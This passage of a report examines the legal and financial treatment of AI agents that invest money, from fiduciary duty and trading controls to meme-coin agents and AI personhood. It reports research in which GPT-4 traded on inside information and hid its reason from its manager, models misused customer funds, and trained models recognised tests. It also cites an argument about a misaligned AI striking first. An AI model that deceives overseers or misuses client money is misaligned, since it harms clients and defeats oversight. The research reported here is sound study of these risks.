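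The duty of care includes reasonably investigating each investment, so that the adviser doesn't rely on materially wrong or incomplete information. An AI agent can do much of this work, but Harrow needs a reason to trust the result.

Harrow and the fund can agree to limit the job, for instance to investing in US software companies. They cannot waive the duty altogether, even if the client is sophisticated, so a clause freeing Harrow from responsibility for everything its AI agent chose would probably be invalid.

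The SEC applies the same duties to "robo-advisers", which manage portfolios automatically. Willkie's *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo Advisers* (2017) lists three areas SEC staff asked them to focus on: what they disclose, whether they collect enough information from clients, and how they check their own compliance. The duty stays with the firm rather than the software because the firm agreed to act for the client and takes the fee.

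The SEC can bring some claims against an adviser for carelessness alone, as it can against companies that sell shares. An adviser who says its software missed a problem comes close to admitting carelessness if nobody tested the software.

Custody rules apply to registered advisers that hold clients' money or can withdraw it. These advisers must generally keep the assets with a bank, broker or other qualified custodian and undergo a surprise inspection each year. An adviser to a fund can send investors audited accounts instead of undergoing the inspection. Power to trade within an account doesn't normally count as custody, but a registered adviser that gives its AI agent a login with withdrawal rights may acquire custody without meaning to. Harrow is exempt from these rules while it remains unregistered, though its investors will probably insist on an audit anyway.

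In the UK, a business that manages other people's investments generally needs authorisation from the FCA. Operating without it is a crime, and clients can usually get out of their contracts. Small fund managers follow lighter rules, but most still need authorisation. The EU is more lenient towards small venture managers. Those managing less than €500 million can often register with their national regulator instead of seeking full authorisation, provided their funds don't borrow to invest and investors can't withdraw for five years. Both systems authorise the firm rather than its software, and the firm's managers must show that they are fit to run it.

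### Controls on automated trading

Regulators dealt with software that trades on exchanges long before they dealt with AI agents. In the US, the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with a direct connection to an exchange. A broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders with an implausible price or size and apparent duplicates. The broker's chief executive certifies these controls every year. The rule also covers customers who direct their own trading through the broker, so it limits what a customer's AI agent can do.

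Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, puts similar duties on investment firms. Because national regulators were applying the rules differently, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published the non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* in February (ESMA, 2026). Under the briefing, a trade is algorithmic if software sets the order's price, timing or size, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. A tool that only suggests an opportunity falls outside the rules if a person decides the rest.

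Firms must set limits on price, order value, order volume, the number of messages, and repeated trades by the same program. Traders can't override these "hard blocks", even by splitting a large order into small ones. ESMA also recommends "soft blocks", which warn the trader before an order reaches the hard limit. A firm must test its software before use and again after any material change, which can include retraining an AI model or replacing a supplier. Its systems must be able to handle twice the highest volume of the past six months, and it must be able to cancel all its open orders at once.

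The same rules apply when a firm buys the software from someone else. It remains "fully and solely responsible" and must be able to stop the trading without the supplier's consent.

### What would have stopped Knight Capital's losses

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in a software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

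Knight's order router split large customer orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the company moved the counter that signaled to this function that an order was complete, and did not retest it. Before the August update, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The update reused the switch that had once turned on the old function. When customer orders arrived that morning, the eighth server started the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer received the signal to stop.

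In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function on them too.

| Missing control | What happened | What the control would have done |
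|---|---|---|
| Second check of the update | Nobody noticed the eighth server | Probably prevented the whole loss |
| Alerts that reach the right people | 97 emails from 8:01 a.m. mentioned the old function, and nobody acted on them | Given staff almost 90 minutes before the market opened |
| Comparison of orders in and out | The router kept filling orders that were already complete | Stopped the trading almost immediately |
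| Capital limit that blocks orders | One account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to the router | Stopped the trading while the positions were small |
| Shutdown procedure | Engineers tried to repair the system while it traded | Limited the loss once people noticed |

Knight had a price limit, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Even where it applied, the limit let through any order within 9.5% of the market price, so it could not stop millions of unwanted trades at ordinary prices. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the market access rule.

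### Which controls suit a private investment

The capital limit carries over best, provided it counts offers that are still open. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders, and a venture fund could make the same mistake. Suppose Harrow has $60 million left to invest and its AI agent sends ten companies term sheets for $10 million each, expecting three to accept. In a falling market, all ten might accept. The term sheets may be non-binding, but Harrow would have to let down at least four founders, some of whom had stopped talking to other funds.

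Checks for duplicates, a second person to review updates, tests after each change and an independent stop control work for private deals too. ESMA's rule on splitting orders also works for them, for the same reason that Larkfield adds up its payments to each supplier.

A price limit is much harder to copy because Larkfield's shares, unlike listed shares, have no market price. Harrow could compare the valuation with similar funding rounds and require a person to explain any large difference, but a price within the normal range can still be far too high for a weak company. Errors also take longer to discover. Knight's staff saw strange positions when the market opened, but Harrow may not learn it overpaid until Larkfield's next round.

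The power to cancel is weaker as well. Harrow can withdraw an unaccepted offer, just as a trading firm can cancel an unfilled order, but once Harrow has signed the purchase agreement and wired the money, no switch will bring the money back. A venture fund therefore needs its strongest control before it signs. It may make only ten investments a year, so it has time to check each one by hand, which would be impossible in fast trading.

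### How well AI models manage money

In Alpha Arena, a public contest run by the research lab Nof1 in autumn 2025, six AI models traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 each. Malik (2025), in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*, reports that the winner gained 22% in two weeks. Only one other model made money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

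| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The ranking says little about skill, because each model traded once, over the same two weeks. Suppose luck alone gives a trader in such a volatile market a 20% chance of gaining 20% or more. With six independent traders, the chance that at least one does so is

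1 − 0.80⁶ ≈ 74%

Later contests have tried to be more realistic. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest in US shares that began in November 2025 and gave each AI agent $10,000 of simulated money. The paper argues that models which explain finance well often fail to trade profitably. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models each had $10,000 of real money to bet on the outcome of events, and nobody could override their decisions. That contest also exposed a weakness of simulations, in which orders always went through, whereas real orders often failed because nobody would take the other side.

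Wang's study is the most careful of these tests. It replayed three periods of the US stock market: a rise in 2026, a slow fall in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Six models made 91 runs in total. Wang then removed the part of each return that came from the general market or from a style such as growth stocks. Investors call the remainder alpha and treat it as a sign of skill.

No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The AI agents' trades did no better than random picks from the same industry. In the 2020 crash, the agents held 69% of their money in shares at the peak and 14% at the bottom, so they sold low and then missed much of the recovery. Following a simple rule of buying rising shares returned 67% that year, more than any AI agent made.

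Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only 8.7 points. A client who sees one good year from an AI agent therefore can't tell whether the next run would repeat it. Modest skill could also go undetected, because a single run would need an alpha of roughly 14% a year to be distinguishable from chance.

Wang tested small and mid-sized models, so stronger ones might do better. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked nine leading models to develop a trading strategy for Chinese shares using data from 2022 and 2023, then tested the strategies on data from 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held every share in equal amounts. The results cover only one market in one year, and trading may be harder than analysis because other traders have usually already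 acted on public information.

Claims of past success need particular care because the tests behind them may use information that wasn't available at the time. In one of Wang's examples, a rule that traded on company news earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date. It lost 0.07% per trade when the test used the minute of publication, because many headlines had come out after the market closed. A venture fund can make the same mistake if it tests its AI agent on founder profiles that were updated after the founders succeeded.

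The evidence that models can pick founders is more encouraging. In *VCBench* (2025), a test on 9,000 anonymised founder profiles, most of the models picked future successes at a higher rate than leading venture firms had. But a real fund must also agree a price and persuade the founder to take its money, and it waits years to learn whether the investment succeeded.

Wang also found that when the instructions asked for 30% cash in uncertain markets, one model reduced its holdings of shares in all six comparisons, by about 30 points on average. For now, the evidence favours using an AI agent to carry out a strategy that people have chosen.

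### Inside information

In 2023 the safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether GPT-4 would break the law under pressure. The model played a trader at a struggling firm. It received a tip about an unannounced merger and had been told that its manager disapproved of trading on such tips. It traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs and usually hid the real reason from the manager when it did.

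That test put one old model in an invented, high-pressure situation, so the rate is weak evidence about current AI agents. Later tests found large differences between models. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues asked models to run a financial firm, and some were much more likely than others to use customers' money to pay the firm's debts. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo reported that special training had cut hidden rule-breaking by the model o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

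A venture fund can face this problem even if nobody tips it off. Suppose a document in Larkfield's data room shows that Larkfield's main supplier, a listed company, is about to recall a product. If Harrow's AI agent also manages a portfolio of listed shares, it could sell the supplier's shares based on that document. Harrow should keep the two jobs in separate systems, so that the trading software has no access to the data room.

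### When both sides use an AI agent

Suppose Larkfield's AI agent sends its invented revenue figure of $2.5 million to an AI agent at Harrow. Harrow's AI agent checks Larkfield's accounts, finds revenue of $2 million, writes "revenue doesn't match" in its working notes, and still recommends the investment. Nobody at Harrow reads the notes, and Harrow invests.

Harrow now wants to argue that it didn't know the true figure, but *Quoine* left open whether a firm knows what only its AI agent has read. Even if Harrow is treated as not knowing, it may lose its fraud claim, because the notes prove that it could have found the true figure and make its reliance on the false one look unreasonable. The SEC could also use the notes to argue that Harrow failed to investigate the investment properly.

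A promise in the purchase agreement protects Harrow better. If Larkfield promises that its revenue is $2.5 million and the figure is false, Harrow can sue for breach without proving fraud. Delaware courts have mostly allowed such claims even when the buyer knew the statement was false, but the state's Supreme Court has not decided the question. The contract can state whether a buyer's knowledge prevents a claim, and whether that knowledge includes what is in an AI agent's logs.

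Each firm also has to check some things outside the conversation between the AI agents, because the agents' agreement doesn't verify anything if both worked from the same document. Harrow still needs direct access to the payment records and needs to call customers itself. Larkfield should confirm, through a contact it found independently, that Harrow exists, has the money and has authorised the deal.

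Agreement means even less if both agents run on the same model. In experiments, some models recognised and preferred their own writing, so Harrow's AI agent might favour Larkfield's pitch for its style. Larkfield could also test hundreds of versions on the same model and send the one that scored best.

The problem grows when many funds use one model. Suppose five funds examine Larkfield, and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

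0.30⁵ ≈ 0.24%

If all five rely on the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 30%. Having five then gives the fund no more protection against that mistake than having one.

Using a different developer's model may do less to avoid shared mistakes than it seems to. In Wang's study, the five models that traded actively came from three companies, yet all of them favoured shares with good news, even though the news didn't predict the following week's returns. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that weaknesses shared by widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks at once.

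FINRA has begun to ask brokers about these systems. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert lists AI agents that devise and carry out trades among the types that its member firms are exploring. Ruppert warns that a badly designed goal could lead an AI agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets, and that AI agents lack the unwritten knowledge that employees pick up at work. For example, an experienced partner at Harrow might know that Larkfield's largest customer always renegotiates in January, which neither AI agent could learn from the documents in the data room.

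## Dealing with an AI agent that has no company behind it

If Larkfield's AI agent misleads Harrow, Harrow can sue Larkfield. But some AI agents ask for money in their own name. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that more than a dozen of them emailed the news site Futurism in six weeks. One, called Yun, wrote that it was trying to earn its first $20 and that every action drained its "internal token budget". The emails did name a company in the background, iLands, which calls itself a "user-generated agent network".

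Software can't own money, so $20 sent to an AI agent goes to whoever controls the account or crypto wallet. The sender's rights depend on what that person or organisation has promised, and if nobody has promised anything, the payment is a gift.

### Truth Terminal

The best-known example is Truth Terminal, an AI agent that posts on X. Andy Ayrey, a web designer in New Zealand, built it from an openly available Llama model. In July 2024 it began talking to the venture investor Marc Andreessen. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, it asked him for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and said it planned to launch a crypto token. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. *Truth Terminal the AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) describes the money as a grant, so Andreessen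 got no shares or claim on later profits.

That October an anonymous developer created Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a meme coin, or crypto token based on a joke. Truth Terminal promoted the coin but did not invent it, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, though some people credited the AI agent with doing so. The article also says that the agent often relies on Ayrey's judgement. The Information reports that Ayrey did not prompt the agent to endorse GOAT. But in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, he says that he chooses among the model's possible continuations and that it has persuaded him to act on its behalf.

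In October 2024 Blockworks valued all GOAT tokens at just under $300 million and the AI agent's wallet at more than $500,000. The total value of the tokens passed $1 billion in November. By December the wallet held about $37.5 million, according to All Global News' *Truth Terminal*. These are paper values, because selling a large holding of a meme coin pushes its price down. By the end of 2025 GOAT had lost more than 90% of its peak value.

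People controlled the wallet throughout. In an October 2024 post quoted in IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey wrote that he managed it and would move it to a trust or something similar. All Global News reports that by December a withdrawal needed approval from both Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council". ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that in January 2025, with a foundation in place, Ayrey and a finance committee accepted an anonymous offer for some of the wallet's Fartcoin, another meme coin. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would move the market. The foundation is meant to be temporary, and the long-term aim is to make Truth Terminal autonomous.

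### ai16z

Unlike Andreessen, who gave money to a project, the buyers of ai16z tokens expected a return. The programmer Shaw Walters launched ai16z in October 2024 as a crypto investment fund managed by an AI agent modelled on Andreessen. The agent was supposed to weigh token holders' investment tips by how well their earlier tips had done. The fund raised about 420 SOL, then worth about $70,000.

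In early January 2025 the tokens were worth about $2.5 billion, many times the value of the fund's own investments. Buyers were mostly paying for the hope that the project's software would become widely used. Later that month the project changed its name to ElizaOS, after Andreessen's firm objected that the old name was too similar to its own, a16z. In November 2025 the project began swapping the old tokens, which by then had lost more than 90% of their peak value, for new ones. The people who ran the project, and the company they had formed, decided on both the new name and the swap.

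### Legal forms that could stand in for personality

Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. An AI agent doesn't have it, but a company does, and the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software could in effect run a company with no owners. His method has three steps:

1. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC) and is its only member, meaning owner.
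2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software decides.
3. The person leaves. The company now has no members, but the agreement still governs it.

The main objection is that the uniform LLC act, which many states have adopted, dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), replies that legislators never meant to let companies run without people and that judges would not read the statutes that way. Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) accepts that the method might work and warns that criminals could exploit it because the company would have no owner to punish. No court appears to have tested the method. A practical obstacle is that US banks must generally identify a person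 who controls a company before they open its account, although a crypto wallet doesn't require this.

Wyoming has taken a less radical approach since 2021 by letting an LLC register as a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Members can run the DAO partly through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain. The DAO still has members, and it needs a registered agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers. Since 2024 the state has also recognised decentralised nonprofit associations with at least 100 members.

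A foundation can operate without owners more safely. In the Cayman Islands, a popular choice for crypto projects, a foundation company may have no members, but it must then have a supervisor to oversee its directors. In a trust, a trustee owns the assets and must use them according to the trust document. An AI agent can't be the beneficiary, but some jurisdictions allow trusts for a purpose, such as keeping software running. US states have long allowed similar trusts for the care of pets.

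| Form | Who controls the assets | Whom an investor can sue | Who can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company without members | The software in theory; in practice, whoever holds the bank login or wallet keys | The company, and possibly its creator | Anyone the operating agreement authorises |
| Wyoming DAO company | The members, partly through code | The company | A member or manager with authority |
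| Foundation company | The directors | The foundation | A director |
| Trust | The trustee | The trustee | The trustee |
| Nothing registered | Whoever holds the wallet keys | The people behind the project | Those people, for themselves and perhaps for one another |

An investor who deals with a registered entity can normally collect only from that entity's assets. A foundation with a respectable name but no assets therefore offers little protection, unless the investor can show that the people running it personally committed fraud.

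### When people become partners by accident

Backers of a project can face much greater liability if they don't register a legal entity. Under the partnership law of most US states, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, whether or not they meant to be. Each is personally liable for the partnership's debts. If ten partners run an AI agent and a court orders them to pay $4 million, a creditor who can't collect from the business may pursue the one partner who has enough money for the full amount.

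Courts have applied older rules to ventures run by code, as in the case of bZx, a crypto lending project. Its founders handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on decisions. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform and delivered the papers through the website's help chat and an online forum. In June 2023 a federal judge in California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down. Nobody had appeared to defend the DAO, which makes the decision a weaker precedent.

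Customers who had lost money in a hack brought a separate case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023). The judge let them argue that the token holders were general partners. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another California judge allowed a similar claim against three investment firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, because the complaint alleged that they took part in running the DAO. He dismissed the claim against a fourth investor because the complaint didn't adequately describe its involvement. Both were early rulings on whether a case could continue, and neither held a token holder liable.

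These rulings suggest that a gift like Andreessen's carries little risk of making the giver a partner. The risk is greater for a fund that buys a large share of the voting tokens and helps decide how the project spends its money. Harrow should therefore insist on a registered entity with limited liability before it votes on anything.

### Is the token a security?

Suppose Juniper, a fictional AI agent, sells a million tokens on X for $1 each. In its posts, Juniper promises trading software by June, names the engineers who will build it, and says that revenue from the software will go towards buying back tokens, which should raise their price. The sale is an offer of securities if it meets the Supreme Court's test in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). Under *Howey*, an investment contract is a security, and it exists when someone invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects profits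 from the efforts of others.

The buyers make **an investment of money** by paying $1 a token. Courts have accepted payment in crypto as money for this purpose. Andreessen's grant would not meet this requirement, because he bought nothing.

**A common enterprise.** Juniper puts the million dollars into one wallet and spends it on one project, so the buyers gain or lose together. Courts disagree about whether other arrangements also count, but pooling like this is the clearest case. The SEC (2026) confirmed in its March 2026 interpretation that a common enterprise is always required.

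**An expectation of profit.** The SEC looks at what the issuer promised before or during the sale. A promise counts for more if it is explicit and comes with milestones, staff, funding and an explanation of how buyers will profit. Juniper's posts include most of this. If Juniper had posted only that the token was "going to the moon", buyers would have had no reasonable basis for expecting a profit from anyone's work.

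**The efforts of others** must be the essential managerial efforts on which the project's success depends. The named engineers will build the software, so Juniper's sale probably meets this requirement.

The last element would be harder to apply if Juniper wrote and ran the trading software without engineers. Its creators might then argue that buyers were relying on a program and not on "others". The SEC treats some tokens, such as bitcoin, as "digital commodities", which are not themselves securities, because their value comes from the "programmatic operation" of a working crypto system. But it describes such a system as having no central party with operational, economic or voting control. If Juniper's creators pay for its servers and can rewrite its instructions, they have that control. A judge would probably also look past the software, because the Supreme Court has told courts to follow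 economic reality over form.

GOAT is a meme coin, a type of token the SEC now classes as a "digital collectible". These are not securities in themselves, because their price depends on popularity and not on anyone's managerial work. Praise from a third party doesn't change that unless the issuer authorised it. A promise that an AI agent posts from the issuer's official account could change it, because the SEC lists official social media accounts among the places where a promise counts. The original ai16z sale looks much closer to an investment contract than GOAT does, because buyers put money into a pool for a person or an AI agent to invest.

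If Juniper's tokens are sold under an investment contract, its creators must register the offer or find an exemption, and posting on X rules out the exemption that forbids general solicitation. Buyers keep their legal claims even if the creators later abandon the project. By then the token may no longer be subject to an investment contract, because nobody could still expect the creators to keep their promises. Davis Polk considers the most prominent open question to be when, and for how long, a token is subject to an investment contract.

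Sellers can use the SEC's interpretation to see how the agency will enforce the law, but courts must still follow *Howey*. As Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) notes, the SEC has asked for comments and may revise the interpretation. State securities law applies separately. A token that falls outside all of these rules can still be worthless, and its buyers would have fewer disclosures to rely on.

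### Should an AI agent have legal personality?

Lawyers have debated this since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee. One objection was that an AI couldn't compensate anyone if it broke the trust's terms. Solum answered that it could carry insurance, as human trustees do. He was more troubled by cases that call for judgement, such as when circumstances change in a way the trust document didn't provide for.

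Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who would let AI agents act as legal agents, also see no conceptual barrier to making them legal persons. They think lawmakers should decide based on the practical results. Legal personhood could help investors because Juniper could sign a contract that binds it, and a court could order payment from Juniper's own wallet without Harrow needing to find out who had created Juniper.

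Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a more ambitious argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They imagine a future AI whose goals conflict with people's. If people can switch it off or take what it has at any moment, it has a reason to strike first, and so do people. Letting it own property and enforce contracts would give both sides something to lose, since each could gain more from years of trade than from a fight. This argument depends on the AI having stable goals that it can pursue over time, so it has little bearing on Yun.

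Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most states could give AI systems legal personality but that none should do so now. People could use these "synthetic fronts" to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Chesterman would rather make AI systems traceable, impose strict duties of oversight, and require money to be set aside for harm. Where a separate entity is useful, an ordinary company with clear limits on liability can serve as one.

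The disagreement is largely about whether the AI agent would be an extra defendant or replace an existing one. Suppose Juniper holds $200,000 and causes $2 million of losses. If its creators have vanished, investors recover 10% of their losses from Juniper, which is better than nothing. If its creators are rich and Juniper's legal personality shields them from liability, investors lose up to $1.8 million that they could have collected under present law. Compulsory insurance would reduce that shortfall, but an insurer would want to know who controls Juniper, and that person could then also be made liable.

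*How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, raises a problem that must be solved before either answer can work. An AI agent can copy itself, split into several or change its model, so it may be unclear which one made a promise. If Juniper signs a contract on Monday and there are 400 copies of it on Tuesday, a court needs to know whether all of them owe the money. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AI systems run but people own. It would hold the property and make the contracts, so a creditor could sue one lasting entity however many copies were running. Investors would get most of the expected benefits of legal personality for AI, and the entity would still have identifiable owners.

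Courts seem unlikely to decide on their own whether an AI agent can be a legal person. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, expects them to face such claims and points out in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024) that the legal definition of a person has changed before. But Claudio Novelli and colleagues conclude in *AI as Legal Persons* (2025) that judges probably won't grant personality unless legislators do so first. They also distinguish between treating personality as a single status and as a bundle of rights that lawmakers can grant separately. On the second view, a legislature could let an AI agent hold a fund for paying claims without giving it any other right.

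### States that have barred it

Several US legislatures have gone the other way:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Ban enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Ban enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Ban enacted in 2024 |
| Tennessee | Both chambers passed SB 837 in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026; no report of its enactment appears to exist |
| Ohio, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Bills pending in June 2026 |

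Sources conflict on whether Tennessee's bill has passed. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed it as pending in June, while *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts it among four that have passed. According to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), the bill reached the governor on 15 April. Tennessee bills become law without a signature unless the governor vetoes them within days, so this one has probably become law. The bill excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". Read literally, this doesn't rule out every kind of legal personality, since a company has legal personality without being a natural person.

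Supporters of the bans on AI personhood mostly want to keep companies responsible. The sponsor of the Oklahoma bill told Kiowa County Press that a company shouldn't be able to shift the blame for a car crash onto its AI (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and too categorical, partly because they close the question permanently. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that legislators in Idaho and Utah defined personhood by genetics, which can't explain why both states treat corporations as persons.

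The bans change little for an investor. No US state recognises an AI agent as a legal person anyway, and a law that denies software legal personhood doesn't clearly stop it from running a company, which is a legal person. If Bayern's method works at all, it might also work in a state with a ban.

### What to establish before sending money

1. **Who receives it.** Get the entity's full legal name and registration number, and look it up in the official register. If there is no entity, get the names of the people who control the wallet and confirm their identities on a video call.
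2. **What the money buys.** The contract should say whether the investor gets shares, a loan, tokens or nothing. A token may carry no right to the project's profits or assets, even when the AI agent's posts imply that it does.
3. **Who signs, and with what authority.** Ask for the resolution or trust document that gives the signatory power to commit the entity. A message from the AI agent is no substitute.
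4. **Who can move the assets.** Find out how many people must approve a withdrawal, and whether one of them could replace the others. A public blockchain shows what a wallet holds but not who has its keys.
5. **Who can change or stop the AI agent.** An investor who is paying for its skill should know who owns the code, who pays for the model and the servers, and what happens to the money if the model's developer withdraws access.
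6. **Whether the offer is legal.** Ask which exemption the seller relies on, or why its lawyers think the token isn't a security, and get the answer in writing from a person.
7. **Whom to sue, where, and for what.** Check that the entity has assets of its own in a country whose courts the investor can use. If the only asset is the token on sale, its price will probably have collapsed by the time the investor wins.
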